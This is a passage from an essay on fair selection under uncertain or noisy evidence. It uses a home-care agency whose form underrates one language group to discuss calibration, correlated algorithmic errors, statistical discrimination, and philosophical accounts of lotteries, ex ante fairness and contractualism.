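These probabilities are calibrated for both groups. But the staff will find 500 qualified applicants after reading about 556 majority-group applications, and will never open one from the minority group. Calibration does not prevent this, because a model can be calibrated without identifying which tenth of the minority applicants are qualified.

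The outcome again depends on the number of places. With 1,100 places, the staff would admit about 900 people from the top 1,000, then read all the minority applications and admit about 200 more. Every qualified minority applicant would get in, and the 90 or so qualified people among the other 9,000 majority applicants would miss out.

Human review is often meant to protect people against a model's errors, and in this example people make every final decision. Rastogi and Joachims point out that an interview or a close reading could reveal which minority applicants are qualified, but only if reviewers get far enough down the list to reach them. The home-care agency would have the same problem if it used its ranking to decide whom to visit for a full assessment.

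This can happen even to a group that is more qualified on average. In another of their examples, a medical trial needs four eligible people. Seventeen candidates have had many diagnostic tests, perhaps because they have health insurance, and eight have had none. The model predicts four eligible people in each group, so an untested candidate is, on average, about twice as likely to be eligible as a tested one. Ranking candidates by their probability of being eligible still puts tested candidates in the first four positions, because test results show that a few of them are very likely to be eligible.

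### Raw scores favour the noisier group

So far the agency has corrected its scores for noise. An agency that does not know how reliable its form is for each group, or chooses to ignore group membership, may rank people by their raw scores instead. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of selection, assuming that true quality has the same normal distribution in both groups and that scores are right on average but noisier for one group. When the selector chooses fewer than half the candidates, it takes too many from the noisier group.

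Noise adds variation to raw scores, so more members of the noisier group have very high or very low ones. Shrinkage then removes more variation than the noise added, which leaves the noisier group with the narrower spread of corrected scores. In the home-care example, the standard deviation of raw scores is 1.12 for A and 1.58 for B, while for the corrected estimates it is 0.89 for A and 0.63 for B. The larger figure is 1.41 times the smaller in both cases, so if the groups are the same size, correction swaps their selection rates.

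The next table compares these rules with one that selects the top 10% of each group. Average need is measured in standard deviations above the population mean, and the last two columns give the chance that an applicant with a true need of 2 gets a place.

| Rule | A selected | B selected | Average need of those selected | Chance for A, need of 2 | Chance for B, need of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
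| Raw scores | 6.2% | 13.8% | 1.24 | 71% | 59% |
| Equal rates | 10% | 10% | 1.34 | 87% | 49% |
| Corrected scores | 13.8% | 6.2% | 1.37 | 94% | 36% |

Selecting applicants at equal rates from each group gives a higher average need than selecting by raw score, because some of the B applicants with high raw scores were lucky. At the raw cutoff of about 1.72, an A applicant has an expected need of 0.8 × 1.72, or 1.38, while a B applicant has an expected need of only 0.69. Replacing some of the B applicants near the cutoff with the next A applicants on the list therefore raises the average. Emelianov and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, equal selection rates always give higher average quality than raw scores, unless the selector chooses exactly half the candidates, when the two rules coincide.

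Raw scores give group B more than twice A's selection rate, but the last column shows that a B applicant with a need of 2 still has a worse chance than an equally needy A applicant. Many of the extra places go to B applicants with less need whose scores were high by chance. A group's share of the places is therefore a poor guide to how its neediest members fare.

Emelianov and colleagues also tested the rules on the results of 384,977 candidates in a 2009 entrance exam for Indian universities. They treated the actual grades as true quality and added artificial noise, with a standard deviation up to ten times as large for women as for men. When the women's scores were much noisier, selecting men and women at equal rates raised the average quality of a small selection by up to about 30%. When the noise was similar for both groups, equal rates lowered it by about 2%, because more of the men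 had very high grades. The test used a real, uneven distribution of grades, but because the noise was artificial, it isn't evidence that the exam itself measured women less reliably.

### What happens when selectors correct for noise

In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance* (2021), Emelianov, Gast and colleagues later added a selector that accounts for how noisy each group's scores are. They found that it takes too few people from the noisier group when it chooses fewer than half the candidates. Requiring equal selection rates cannot improve its average result, because it already makes the best use of the information it has. But the loss from requiring them has an upper limit, which depends on the number of places, the size of the noisier group and the difference in spread between the groups' scores.

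For the home-care agency with places for 10% of applicants, that limit means the average need of those selected can be at most about 12.5% higher with corrected scores than with equal rates. The actual difference is about 2% (1.37 versus 1.34). Equal rates raise group B's selection rate from 6.2% to 10% with only a small drop in average need, though some A applicants lose places they would otherwise have had.

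Emelianov and colleagues advise policymakers to find out which kind of selector they have before imposing equal rates, because the rule would take places from the noisier group in one case and give it places in the other. They expect this to be fairly easy, since only the correcting selector uses group membership. It may be harder with a model that learns from data. A model that predicts benefit and has the language of an application form as an input can give less weight to answers in group B's language without a record of who belongs to group B.

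All these results treat candidates' qualities as fixed. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau, 2022) instead models candidates who can raise their quality through effort, and a selector who corrects for noise and gives everyone chosen the same reward. When the reward is small and places are scarce enough, the noisier group still gets too few places. When the reward is large and effort is equally burdensome for both groups, members of the noisier group work harder on average, and the other group gets too few places. In the wage model, by contrast, noisy tests discourage people from investing in skills. But pay in that model rises gradually with the estimate, whereas candidates here get either the whole reward or nothing.

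If effort is harder for one group, for example because its members cannot easily afford preparatory courses, that group gets too few places when the reward is large, regardless of which group has the noisier scores. Emelianov and colleagues also find cases in which requiring equal selection rates improves the quality of the selection, even when the selector already corrects for noise, because the rule changes how hard people work. These findings fit college admissions and hiring better than home care, where applicants cannot strengthen their claims by working harder and nobody would want them to become needier to get a place.

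## What changes when the same group is discounted every time

A discount can be systematic in two ways. It may apply to the same group in every decision, or it may be based on the same doubt in every decision. These often occur together, but either can occur alone.

| | A separate doubt about each claimant | One doubt about all the claimants |
|---|---|---|
| The discount moves from person to person | Medical records are missing, for different applicants each time | Nobody knows whether night visits prevent falls, and people from every group ask for them |
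| The discount stays on one group | The intake form measures need poorly in group B's language | Nobody knows whether crabs can suffer |

A good trial of night visits would settle every request for them, but if the agency discovers that one B applicant has high need, it learns almost nothing about the next. The poor form and the doubt about crabs both produce group discounts, though the risks differ.

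### A hundred claims, each 80% likely

Suppose 100 claimants each have an 80% chance of having a full claim to some good and a 20% chance of having no claim. Each competes with someone who certainly has a full claim, so a system that ranks by expected value refuses all 100. On average, 80 of them have full claims, whether the uncertainty is independent for each claimant or shared by the whole group.

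If the doubts are independent, the number of full claims the system overrides has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 4. That number will almost certainly be between 70 and 90, and the chance that it is 100 is about one in five billion. If one fact settles every case, there is an 80% chance that all 100 refusals override full claims and a 20% chance that none do. The standard deviation is then 100 × √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40.

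Making more decisions helps only when the doubts are independent. With 10,000 claimants, the standard deviation is 40 (0.4% of the claimants) if the doubts are independent, but 4,000 (still 40%) if a single doubt applies to all of them. Many real cases lie in between. If the correlation between any two of the 100 claims is only 0.1, the standard deviation is about 13.

An agency that cares only about the average number of overridden claims has no reason to distinguish a single doubt about the whole group from separate doubts about each member. Whether it is worse to risk overriding every claim at once depends on how much weight correlated losses deserve, which is a question about ex post fairness. With separate doubts, the agency will still almost certainly pass over about 80 people with full claims.

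### Losses that fall on the same people

Repetition also affects how refusals are spread across people's lives. In the earlier example, where there were places for 10% of applicants, a person with a true need of 2 had a 94% chance of getting a place if they were in group A and a 36% chance if they were in group B. Suppose everyone with this level of need applies for four such goods over several years and is assessed afresh each time.

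If the form is worse for group B in all four assessments, a high-need applicant from B can expect about 2.6 refusals and one from A about 0.2. The chance of being refused all four times is 17% for the B applicant and about one in 77,000 for the A applicant. If the form is instead worse for B in two assessments and worse for A by the same amount in the other two, each applicant can expect 1.4 refusals and has about a 0.15% chance of four. When the groups are the same size, the total number of refusals is the same in both cases. But when the form is always worse for B, 8.4% of all high-need applicants are refused every time, over fifty times as many as when the disadvantage is split evenly.

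Reusing an old assessment makes this worse. If all four decisions rely on the same score, one unlucky result affects all of them, and 64% of the high-need B applicants lose every time.

Early losses can also affect later claims. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) distinguish exclusion by many decision-makers at once from "patterned inequality", in which receiving one good makes a person more likely to receive the next. In their example, medical care goes to patients with longer life expectancy, which depends partly on the care they had before.

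Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that receiving a good usually reduces a person's need for it, so we should not expect the same people to keep having the strongest claims. In home care, A applicants who get places leave the queue and B applicants move up. But this protects B applicants only if the queue gets shorter, because they will wait as long as enough A applicants with higher estimates keep arriving.

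### Refusals that coincide

An unexplained rejection by one employer matters less if the next employer might decide differently. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman therefore focus on arbitrary decisions that spread. As *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports, they argue that systemic exclusion, in which the same people lose out everywhere, is unfair to them even if the system is accurate overall. This could happen in hiring because, according to Jain and colleagues, more than 60 of the 100 largest US companies use software from the same vendor, HireVue.

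Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure this. They first calculate the share of people who get a bad result from every decision-maker, which later papers call the systemic exclusion rate. They then compare it with the rate that would occur if the decisions were unrelated:

homogenisation = share of people who fail everywhere / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

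Here f₁ is the first decision-maker's failure rate, f₂ the second's, and so on. If three agencies each refuse half their applicants and their decisions are independent, 12.5% of people are refused by all three. If the agencies use the same ranking, 50% are, and the ratio is 4.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing training data raises this ratio, counting a wrong prediction as a failure. In one set of tests, they trained models on US census data to predict people's employment, income and health insurance. Models trained on the same individuals generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples, but their error rates were almost identical, so an audit of accuracy alone would have missed the difference. Sharing a large pre-trained model gave mixed results, and in the image tests the models trained from scratch had the most overlap in their failures.

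The overlap was much stronger for individuals than for racial groups, where the ratio stayed close to 1. Group discounts could still be a problem, because the group measure can hide large differences when refusals are common. The measure multiplies each group's failure rates across the decision-makers, averages the results and divides by the overall expected rate. With places for 10% of applicants, the home-care agency refuses 86.2% of A and 93.8% of B. If three agencies did the same, the group ratio would be only about 1.005, although B applicants would get places less than half as often as A applicants.

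Institutions may make similar mistakes even when they buy different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while chance would produce 33%. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

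Kim and colleagues then had 20 models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs, and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates for the job, and the test measured how often individuals were excluded, not groups. Most of the models were from 2024. The link between accuracy and shared errors is a reason to expect today's much stronger models to agree at least as often, but it does not show how often.

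Fewer interviews do not necessarily mean fewer jobs. Hedden and Raghavan argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people miss out however many algorithms there are. In one example, two firms each hire one of three candidates. A given candidate is left out a third of the time, whether the firms share a randomly generated ranking (2 of the 6 possible rankings) or each have their own (12 of the 36 possible pairs). When Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each filled one vacancy, sharing a model even helped the applicants who were hired, because the best-rated candidates got several offers and could choose between them. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of sending many applications. A person who sent 30 instead of one was about seven times as likely to get a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model.

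Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that a shared algorithm leaves the same people out every year. A good algorithm's ranking changes as candidates gain qualifications and do new work, while separate algorithms can keep excluding the same person. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Each firm hires its top candidate, so A and C get jobs and B does not. If both rankings reverse the following year, the firms hire A and C again and B still has no job.

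This is a good answer to the worry that using one model always means more exclusion. It is less reassuring about a group discount, because group membership, unlike qualifications, usually stays the same from year to year. Using several models helps group B only if the models have different gaps in their evidence. If every agency relies on the same badly translated form, B applicants will face a discount everywhere, whichever software the agencies buy.

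Shared algorithms can be bad for the institutions too. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that when several decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the method each would have used alone. This can happen because separate methods together draw on more information.

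### How a discount can sustain itself

A false belief about a group can last when nobody sees how the people turned away would have performed. Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, studied this with a model in which firms take turns hiring one worker each. All the firms want the most skilled candidate, and none is prejudiced. They use the records of earlier hires to learn how to interpret applications, and they keep separate estimates for two groups that are in fact identical.

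If the first few minority workers happen to perform badly, firms underestimate minority candidates and hire fewer of them, which leaves fewer results to correct the estimate. Overestimates do not last, because firms hire members of the overestimated group and see how they perform. In the worst case, which Komiyama and Noda call perpetual underestimation, firms never hire another minority worker.

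Whether the underestimation persists depends on the number of candidates from each group. If one candidate from each group applies for every job, the majority candidate is sometimes so weak that even an underestimated minority candidate gets hired. Firms learn from those hires, and the average loss per hire shrinks toward zero. But if one minority candidate competes with many majority candidates, at least one of them will nearly always look better. Komiyama and Noda proved that there can be a substantial chance of perpetual underestimation in this case. Over 1,000 hires, ten majority candidates per job are enough for the proof to apply. In their simulations, perpetual underestimation was rare when the groups were equal in size and became more common as the majority grew.

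A small language group applying for home care is in the same position as the minority in this model. One possible remedy is for the system to accept some applicants it is uncertain about, so that it can learn about them.

The firms in Komiyama and Noda's model are mistaken about the minority. The economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury showed in 1993 that a low expectation can also be self-fulfilling. In their model, workers decide whether to train for a better job. Employers see each worker's group and an imperfect test result, but not whether the worker has trained.

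Suppose a worker gains 10 points from getting the job and loses between 0 and 10 points by training, with workers spread evenly across that range. Trained workers clearly pass the test 40% of the time and otherwise get an unclear result. Untrained workers get an unclear result 30% of the time and otherwise fail. An employer loses twice as much by hiring an untrained worker as it gains by hiring a trained one, so employers accept an unclear result only if the worker is at least two-thirds likely to have trained.

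If employers think that 70% of a group have trained, they estimate that a worker with an unclear result has an 82% chance of being trained, and they accept the worker. Training then raises a worker's chance of getting the job from 30% to 100%. That is worth 7 points, so the 70% of workers with costs below 7 train. If employers think that only 40% have trained, they estimate that a worker with an unclear result has a 57% chance of being trained, and they reject the worker. Training then raises the chance of getting the job from zero to 40%. That is worth 4 points, so 40% of workers train. Employers could hold the first belief about group A and the second about group B, and be right about both, even though the groups started out identical and the test is equally accurate for each.

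No single employer can end this pattern, because workers respond to what employers in general do. Under this pattern, a discount can be accurate and still partly result from earlier discounting. Home-care applicants make a similar investment when they find an interpreter or collect doctors' letters. If B applicants expect a refusal, some may make less effort, and their weaker applications would then justify more doubt.

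### The cost of a common generalisation

In *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, Renée Jorgensen (then writing as Bolinger) argues that repetition can turn a small risk into a serious wrong. One of her examples happened to the historian John Hope Franklin. The night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom, he hosted a dinner at the Cosmos Club, where a woman gave him her coat-check ticket and told him to fetch her coat. Franklin was one of the club's very few Black members, while nearly all of its many attendants were Black, so the statistics seemed to support her guess that he was an attendant.

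Jorgensen thinks the woman was still wrong to treat the guess as settled. How much evidence a person needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and here the harm goes beyond one embarrassing moment. Many people infer low status from race, so Franklin faced the same risk in many places and could do little to avoid it. Repeated risks like this deprive people of opportunities and lead them to change how they live. Jorgensen concludes that a risk concentrated on one group is worse than the same risk spread at random, and that anyone who relies on a common stereotype contributes to a collective harm in a way that someone with an odd private theory about a group does not.

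Jorgensen applies this to a well-known legal puzzle. The Blue Bus Company runs 90% of the buses in a town, and an unidentified bus injures someone. Most people think a court should not hold Blue Bus liable on that figure alone. Yet if two companies had equal fleets, many would accept the word of a witness who is right only 80% of the time. Jorgensen explains the difference by noting that a court relying on market share would blame Blue Bus for every unexplained crash. In 100 such crashes, it would make ten mistakes, all against Blue Bus. With equal fleets and the witness, it would make about twenty mistakes, ten against each company. Blue Bus suffers ten mistakes either way, so its complaint about the market-share rule must be partly that its competitor suffers none.

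Jorgensen's objection to treating a probable claim as settled does not apply to the home-care agency, because a ranking by expected value accounts for the chance that the claim is false. However, her point about concentrated risk doesn't depend on what the decision-maker believes. A B applicant with high need faces a greater risk of being passed over in every round, even if the agency never assumes that the person's need is low.

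### Discounts that build on earlier injustice

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2024) gives more weight to history than to repetition. She argues that if an action will compound an earlier injustice, that is a reason against it. Past injustice can distort data, in which case better data will help. But it can also cause real differences in people's health, wealth or skills, and decisions based on accurate data will then carry the injustice forward. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Past injustice and future harm* describes her example of a woman who has suffered domestic abuse and applies for life insurance. The abuse raises her risk of dying, so a higher premium would reflect her risk accurately, but it would make her pay for what somebody else did to her.

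Whether the home-care discount compounds an injustice depends on why the form works badly for group B. If public services ignored B speakers for decades, even a single low ranking adds to the effects of that neglect. If B speakers began arriving last year and a translation is under way, there may be no earlier injustice to compound. But if the agency then left the form unrepaired for years without good reason, later decisions that relied on its old scores would compound the agency's own failure. Hellman's principle gives the agency a reason against compounding injustice but doesn't prohibit it, so the agency would still have to weigh that reason against the benefit that other applicants would lose.

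### Whether permissible decisions can add up to a wrong

If each decision is permissible, anyone who objects to the whole series still faces the earlier challenge to say which one went wrong.

Cases involving many small contributions show that this demand is too strong. Mogensen's *Racial Profiling and Cumulative Injustice* adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Many torturers each turn a dial once, raising the voltage of an electric shock so slightly that the victim cannot feel the difference. By the end the victim is in agony. Nobody can identify the turn that made the pain worse, yet it seems clear that the torturers acted wrongly. Mogensen concludes that there is more reason to avoid an act if it will be part of a pattern of similar acts that together lead to a very bad outcome. Some philosophers deny that changes with no individual effect on the pain can together have a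 large effect, and Mogensen accepts that they will not be persuaded.

Unlike the torturers, who benefit nobody, the agency gives each place to someone with a claim of their own. Mogensen's other example, commuters who pollute a city by driving, is closer to home care because each journey is useful. One more car makes no noticeable difference to the air, but the harm from all the cars can outweigh the convenience of driving. In home care, the gains from choosing A also add up, so repetition changes the verdict only if the losses grow faster than the gains.

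Repeated refusals might do more harm when they all fall on the same person. Suppose a first refusal does 1 point of harm, a second 2, a third 3 and a fourth 4. Four refusals then do 10 points of harm if one person bears them all, and 4 points if four people bear one each. This supports the view that repetition matters, but defenders of expected value can reply that the agency should have included the applicant's history when it calculated the benefit of a place. If it had, it might have ranked that person higher.

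The agency cannot make such a correction if it refuses a hundred different B applicants once each. No individual has accumulated losses, so any extra wrong must come from what happens to the applicants as members of a group. Mogensen defends this possibility for racial profiling. He considers a Black man who faces racial profiling by the police and also pays more for car insurance because he is a man. Mogensen thinks both practices are somewhat unfair, but that only the profiling is part of racial oppression, a larger pattern in which many separate injustices lower the standing of a whole group. Members have a stake in that standing because belonging to the group often matters to their identity and self-respect.

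On this view, how serious the discount is depends on what else happens to group B. Losing out in one queue may be a minor unfairness if B speakers do well in housing, employment and medical care, but the same 1.6-point gap contributes to a much worse unfairness if they face similar discounts in all three. The home-care agency is responsible for only part of that larger unfairness.

A single agency with a ranking also differs from many people who act separately. Each torturer or commuter controls one act, but the home-care agency chose a rule that it knew would apply to every applicant, so one decision produced the whole series. Even someone who rejects Mogensen's principle can ask whether the agency should have adopted that rule, and showing that each placement followed it correctly does not answer the question.

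## Whether the discounted group had a fair chance

We can judge the home-care agency's rule by the chance it gives each applicant before anyone knows who will get a place. Economists often value those chances only for the total benefit they produce, and a theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955 seems to support this view.

### Harsanyi's theorem and Diamond's objection

Harsanyi assumed that individuals and society should both rank risky policies by expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is. He also assumed the ex ante Pareto principle, that one policy is better than another if it gives everyone better prospects. It follows that society must rank policies by a weighted sum of individuals' expected utilities, as Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022) state in *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment*.

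The proof starts from the premise that if two policies are equally good for everyone, society has no reason to prefer either. Society's ranking can therefore depend only on people's expected utilities. If a coin toss decides between two policies, each person's expected utility is the average of what they would get under each policy, and society's value for the toss must also be the average of its values for the two. Only a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, possibly plus a constant, always preserves these averages. If everyone counts equally, the weights are equal.

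In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's formula with an example. Two people have an equal claim to one good, which would be worth 1 to either of them. Giving it to the first person produces expected utilities of 1 and 0, and tossing a coin produces 0.5 and 0.5. Both pairs add up to 1, so the formula ranks the two policies equally. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the second person a "fair shake".

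*Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) traces the conflict to State Dominance, the principle that two policies are equally good if they lead to equally good outcomes however the uncertainty turns out. Suppose a coin toss gives the good to the first person on heads and to the second on tails. Heads has the same result as giving the good to the first person outright. Tails gives it to the second person instead, which is no better or worse. Anyone who prefers the toss must therefore reject State Dominance or describe the outcomes differently.

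Broome took the second course and counted losing a fair toss as a different outcome from being passed over without one. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this, but point out that it leaves open exactly how to redescribe the outcomes and whether anyone can do so consistently. They also explore the possibility that a 50% chance of a kidney is worth more to a patient than half the value of a kidney. If so, a toss would give the patients more value in total than giving the kidney to one of them outright.

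### Why a slightly weaker claim should get a chance

Diamond's two people have equal claims, whereas the agency expects an A applicant to gain more. Broome's theory covers this case too. A single place can't be divided in proportion to people's claims, so Broome would give each claimant a proportionate chance of getting it, which he calls a "surrogate satisfaction".

Jain and colleagues set out his argument for including weaker claims. If two people have equal claims, fairness requires giving them equal chances. It would be strange if weakening one claim slightly cut that person's chance from a half to zero, but a ranking does this. A weighted lottery avoids this sudden drop by giving chances in proportion to the strength of each claim. If the claims have strengths of 1 and 0.9, the chances are 1/1.9 and 0.9/1.9, or about 53% and 47%.

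Two high-need applicants should therefore get equal chances if claims depend on actual need, and the B applicant should get a slightly smaller chance if claims depend on the evidence. Neither view supports giving the B applicant no chance.

Other considerations can still outweigh fairness. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) discusses a choice between saving five people and saving one. He thinks the only fair procedure is to toss a coin, but that one should save the five anyway, because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. An extra 0.1 of expected benefit is a much weaker reason to override fairness than four extra lives.

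Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, gives lotteries a smaller role, arguing that the fairness of the outcome always comes first and that a chance can add to fairness only after that. On his view, B should get a chance only if giving B the place would be as fair an outcome as giving it to A. That might hold if their actual needs are equal, but not if the evidence makes B's claim weaker.

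### The same doubt, rotating and fixed

Suppose two people, A and B, compete for one good in each of many rounds. The good is worth 1 to the person whose claim is certain and has an expected value of 0.9 to the person whose claim is in doubt. Under a ranking by expected value, the person whose claim is certain always gets the good. The table shows each person's average expected benefit per round under the ranking and under a coin toss.

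| | A: ranking | B: ranking | A: coin toss | B: coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doubt alternates between A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| The doubt always falls on B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

When the doubt alternates between the two people, each has the certain claim in half the rounds, so the ranking gives each an average expected value of 0.5 per round. With a coin toss, each also wins half the time, but half of those wins come when the good has an expected value of only 0.9. Each person's average is then 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.475, so both are better off with the ranking.

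When the doubt always falls on B, the ranking gives A everything. In both rows, the ranking's total is 1 and the coin toss's is 0.95, so the ranking is higher by Harsanyi's sum by the same margin. But B now has a complaint that nobody has when the doubt alternates. B loses 0.45 a round compared with the toss, and nobody can tell B that the ranking serves B's interests too.

The alternating case also shows a limit to Broome's argument. A weighted lottery in every round would give each person about 0.476, less than the 0.5 they get from the ranking. In any single round, the person in doubt has no chance under the ranking and seems to have a complaint, but across the series both people would reject the lottery. Philosophers disagree about how lotteries should treat time. Gerard Vong argues that Broome's lotteries, which take place at a single moment, are unfair in cases that extend over time,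 and Le Blevennec responds in *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries* (2023).

The comparison still works even though most people apply for home care only once. Suppose all applicants face the same risk of their medical records going missing, and two of them will compete, exactly one with missing records. Before the records go missing, each has an even chance of being the certain claimant, and can expect 0.5 under the ranking and 0.475 under the coin toss. A B applicant, by contrast, can know before filling in the form that it works badly in their language. Each B applicant therefore has an individual complaint, which doesn't depend on any harm to the group as a whole.

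Alternation gives the same two people equal numbers of goods if they compete repeatedly, but when people apply only once, it gives them just equal chances, and half of them get nothing. Someone who judges by outcomes may find equal chances inadequate.

### Justifying the rule to each person

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism holds that an action is right only if it is justifiable to every individual. People can object only on their own behalf, and many small complaints cannot combine to outweigh one large one. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) developed a version for risky choices, ex ante contractualism, which measures a person's complaint by what a policy offered them before anyone knew the result.

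Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the theory through Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of full protection and a 0.1% chance of none.
- Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children and is certain to fail for 1,000 known children with a particular genetic trait.

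If a healthy life is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, then Vaccine 2 has an expected value of 9.99 for any one child, compared with 8 for Vaccine 1. Frick argues that someone who cared only about that child would choose Vaccine 2, and that the same is true for every other child. Vaccine 3 leads to about as many deaths as Vaccine 2, but 1,000 children have nothing to gain from it. His theory therefore ranks Vaccine 2 above Vaccine 1, and Vaccine 1 above Vaccine 3.

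Alternating doubt resembles Vaccine 2, because the policy is in everyone's interest beforehand, while a group discount resembles Vaccine 3. But the vaccine example makes B's case look stronger than it is. A child who would die under Vaccine 3 has far more at stake than a child who would have a paralysed leg, whereas A and B have almost the same amount at stake. B loses 0.45 if the ranking is chosen over the coin toss, and A loses 0.5 if the toss is chosen instead. If these are the only options and the strength of a complaint depends only on the size of the loss, A has the stronger complaint and the ranking wins.

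The result changes if each person compares a policy with the one that would have been best for them. B could have received every good, for an expected value of 0.9, so B's complaint against the ranking is 0.9. The largest complaint against the coin toss is A's, at 0.5. A lottery that gives A a 52.6% chance does better still, because each person's complaint is then 0.474 and any other lottery leaves one of them with a larger complaint. Broome's proportional rule gives the same chances. A contractualist might also give extra weight to B's complaint because the ranking leaves B with no prospects. Ex ante contractualism explains why B has a complaint, but that complaint is enough to reject the ranking only with a further assumption of this kind.

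### When nobody has checked who will lose

Rüger's main objection concerns losers whose identity is unknown. Suppose tests show that Vaccine 3 will fail for exactly 1,000 children, but a computer fault destroys the record of their names. As far as anyone knows, each child again has a 99.9% chance of full protection, so Frick's theory now permits a vaccine it would have ruled out had the names survived. Rüger sees no important difference, because 1,000 children are doomed in either case.

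Rüger makes the point more sharply with a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. The villain offers to shoot either at the ordinary box, which will kill the person inside, or at the other 25. The heavy glass will stop the bullets, but flying debris will reduce the well-being of each hostage in those boxes from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualism requires saving her, because nobody else stands to lose nearly as much. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected well-being of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Ex ante contractualism then lets one person die to spare 25 people a minor injury. Rüger argues that contractualists set out to avoid this kind of adding up.

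The objection matters for allocation systems because an agency often does not know which applicants its form measures badly. If complaints depend on what the agency knows, it could remove B's complaint by deleting the applicants' languages from its records. Frick's theory partly guards against this. He discusses a very expensive test that could identify the doomed children, and his justification to each child refers to reasonable limits on what people should spend to find out. An agency that could cheaply check its form in each language could not rely on that justification.

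Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, proposes a different solution, using two cases from Michael Otsuka. In the first, a government must stop a deadly comet. One way of doing so will cost Bob Johnson, a Floridian, a leg. Another will spread dust over California and kill the one resident, out of forty million, who has a particular genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that is, so each named Californian seems to face a tiny risk. Steuwer argues that the person with the predisposition still faces certain death and has a full complaint. In the second case, a truly random roulette wheel picks the victim. Nobody's fate is settled beforehand, and Steuwer would allow the government to use the wheel. Otsuka would spare the Californians in both cases.

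By Steuwer's standard, B applicants have a complaint whether or not the agency has noticed the problem, because the form already covers their language badly. But any applicant whose records have gone missing before the agency decides also has a complaint, noticed or not. The contrast with rotating doubt therefore holds only if one judges the ranking when the agency adopts it, before chance has determined whose records will go missing.

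Frick also accepts that other moral principles must correct his theory when many lives are at stake. Suppose rescuers can save Jones, a trapped miner, or use the money to reduce each of the other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. With 100 other miners, Frick would save Jones, even though the safety measures would be expected to save two lives. With 1,000, the measures would be expected to save 20 lives, and he concedes that his theory goes too far. Rüger finds the correction ad hoc, but it would allow the home-care agency to keep its ranking if a lottery sacrificed enough benefit.

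### Choosing without knowing who one will be

Harsanyi had another argument for adding up utilities. He asked what people would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone in society, a device now known as a veil of ignorance. Behind the veil, a person is equally likely to be A or B. When the doubt always falls on B, that person's expected value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 under the ranking and 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.475 under the coin toss. These figures are the same as when the doubt alternates, so the two cases don't differ behind the veil.

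Defenders of B can reply that B never had a real chance of being A. If the doubt alternates between A and B, B gets half the goods. If it always falls on B, B gets none, and agreement to the rule behind the veil would not change that. This reply treats A and B as separate people with separate complaints, as contractualists do, whereas Harsanyi adds their welfare together. The veil will persuade only people who already think that one person's gain can make up for another's loss.

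The reply also assumes that each person has definite chances. Anna Mahtani shows in *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* that a person's prospects can depend on how the decision-maker describes that person. A doctor has one dose of medicine and two patients, Alice and Belinda. She knows that Ms Smith arrived first and Ms Jones is late, but not which of them is Alice. A full dose is worth 10 to a patient and half a dose is worth 4. If the doctor gives the dose to whoever arrived first, Alice and Belinda each have an expected value of 5. Splitting it gives each of them 4, so treating the first arrival seems better for both. But under their surnames, the same policy gives Ms Smith 10 and Ms Jones 0, so a split would be better for Ms Jones.

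Such descriptions are easy to invent. Suppose a coin has landed where no one can see it. Let "the first person" be A if it shows heads and B if it shows tails, and let "the second person" be the other one. Even if the doubt always falls on B, the ranking gives the first and second person 0.5 each, compared with 0.475 from tossing another coin for every good. The description in effect puts A and B behind a veil of ignorance, so the ranking looks better for everyone even though B will never receive anything.

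Mahtani considers two ways to repair the Pareto principle. The first counts a policy as better for everyone if it is better for everyone under at least one set of descriptions. She rejects it because it turns the principle into a version of utilitarianism. She prefers the second, which requires the policy to be better for everyone under every set. The policy fails this requirement when the doubt always falls on B, because B's own name is one of the descriptions.

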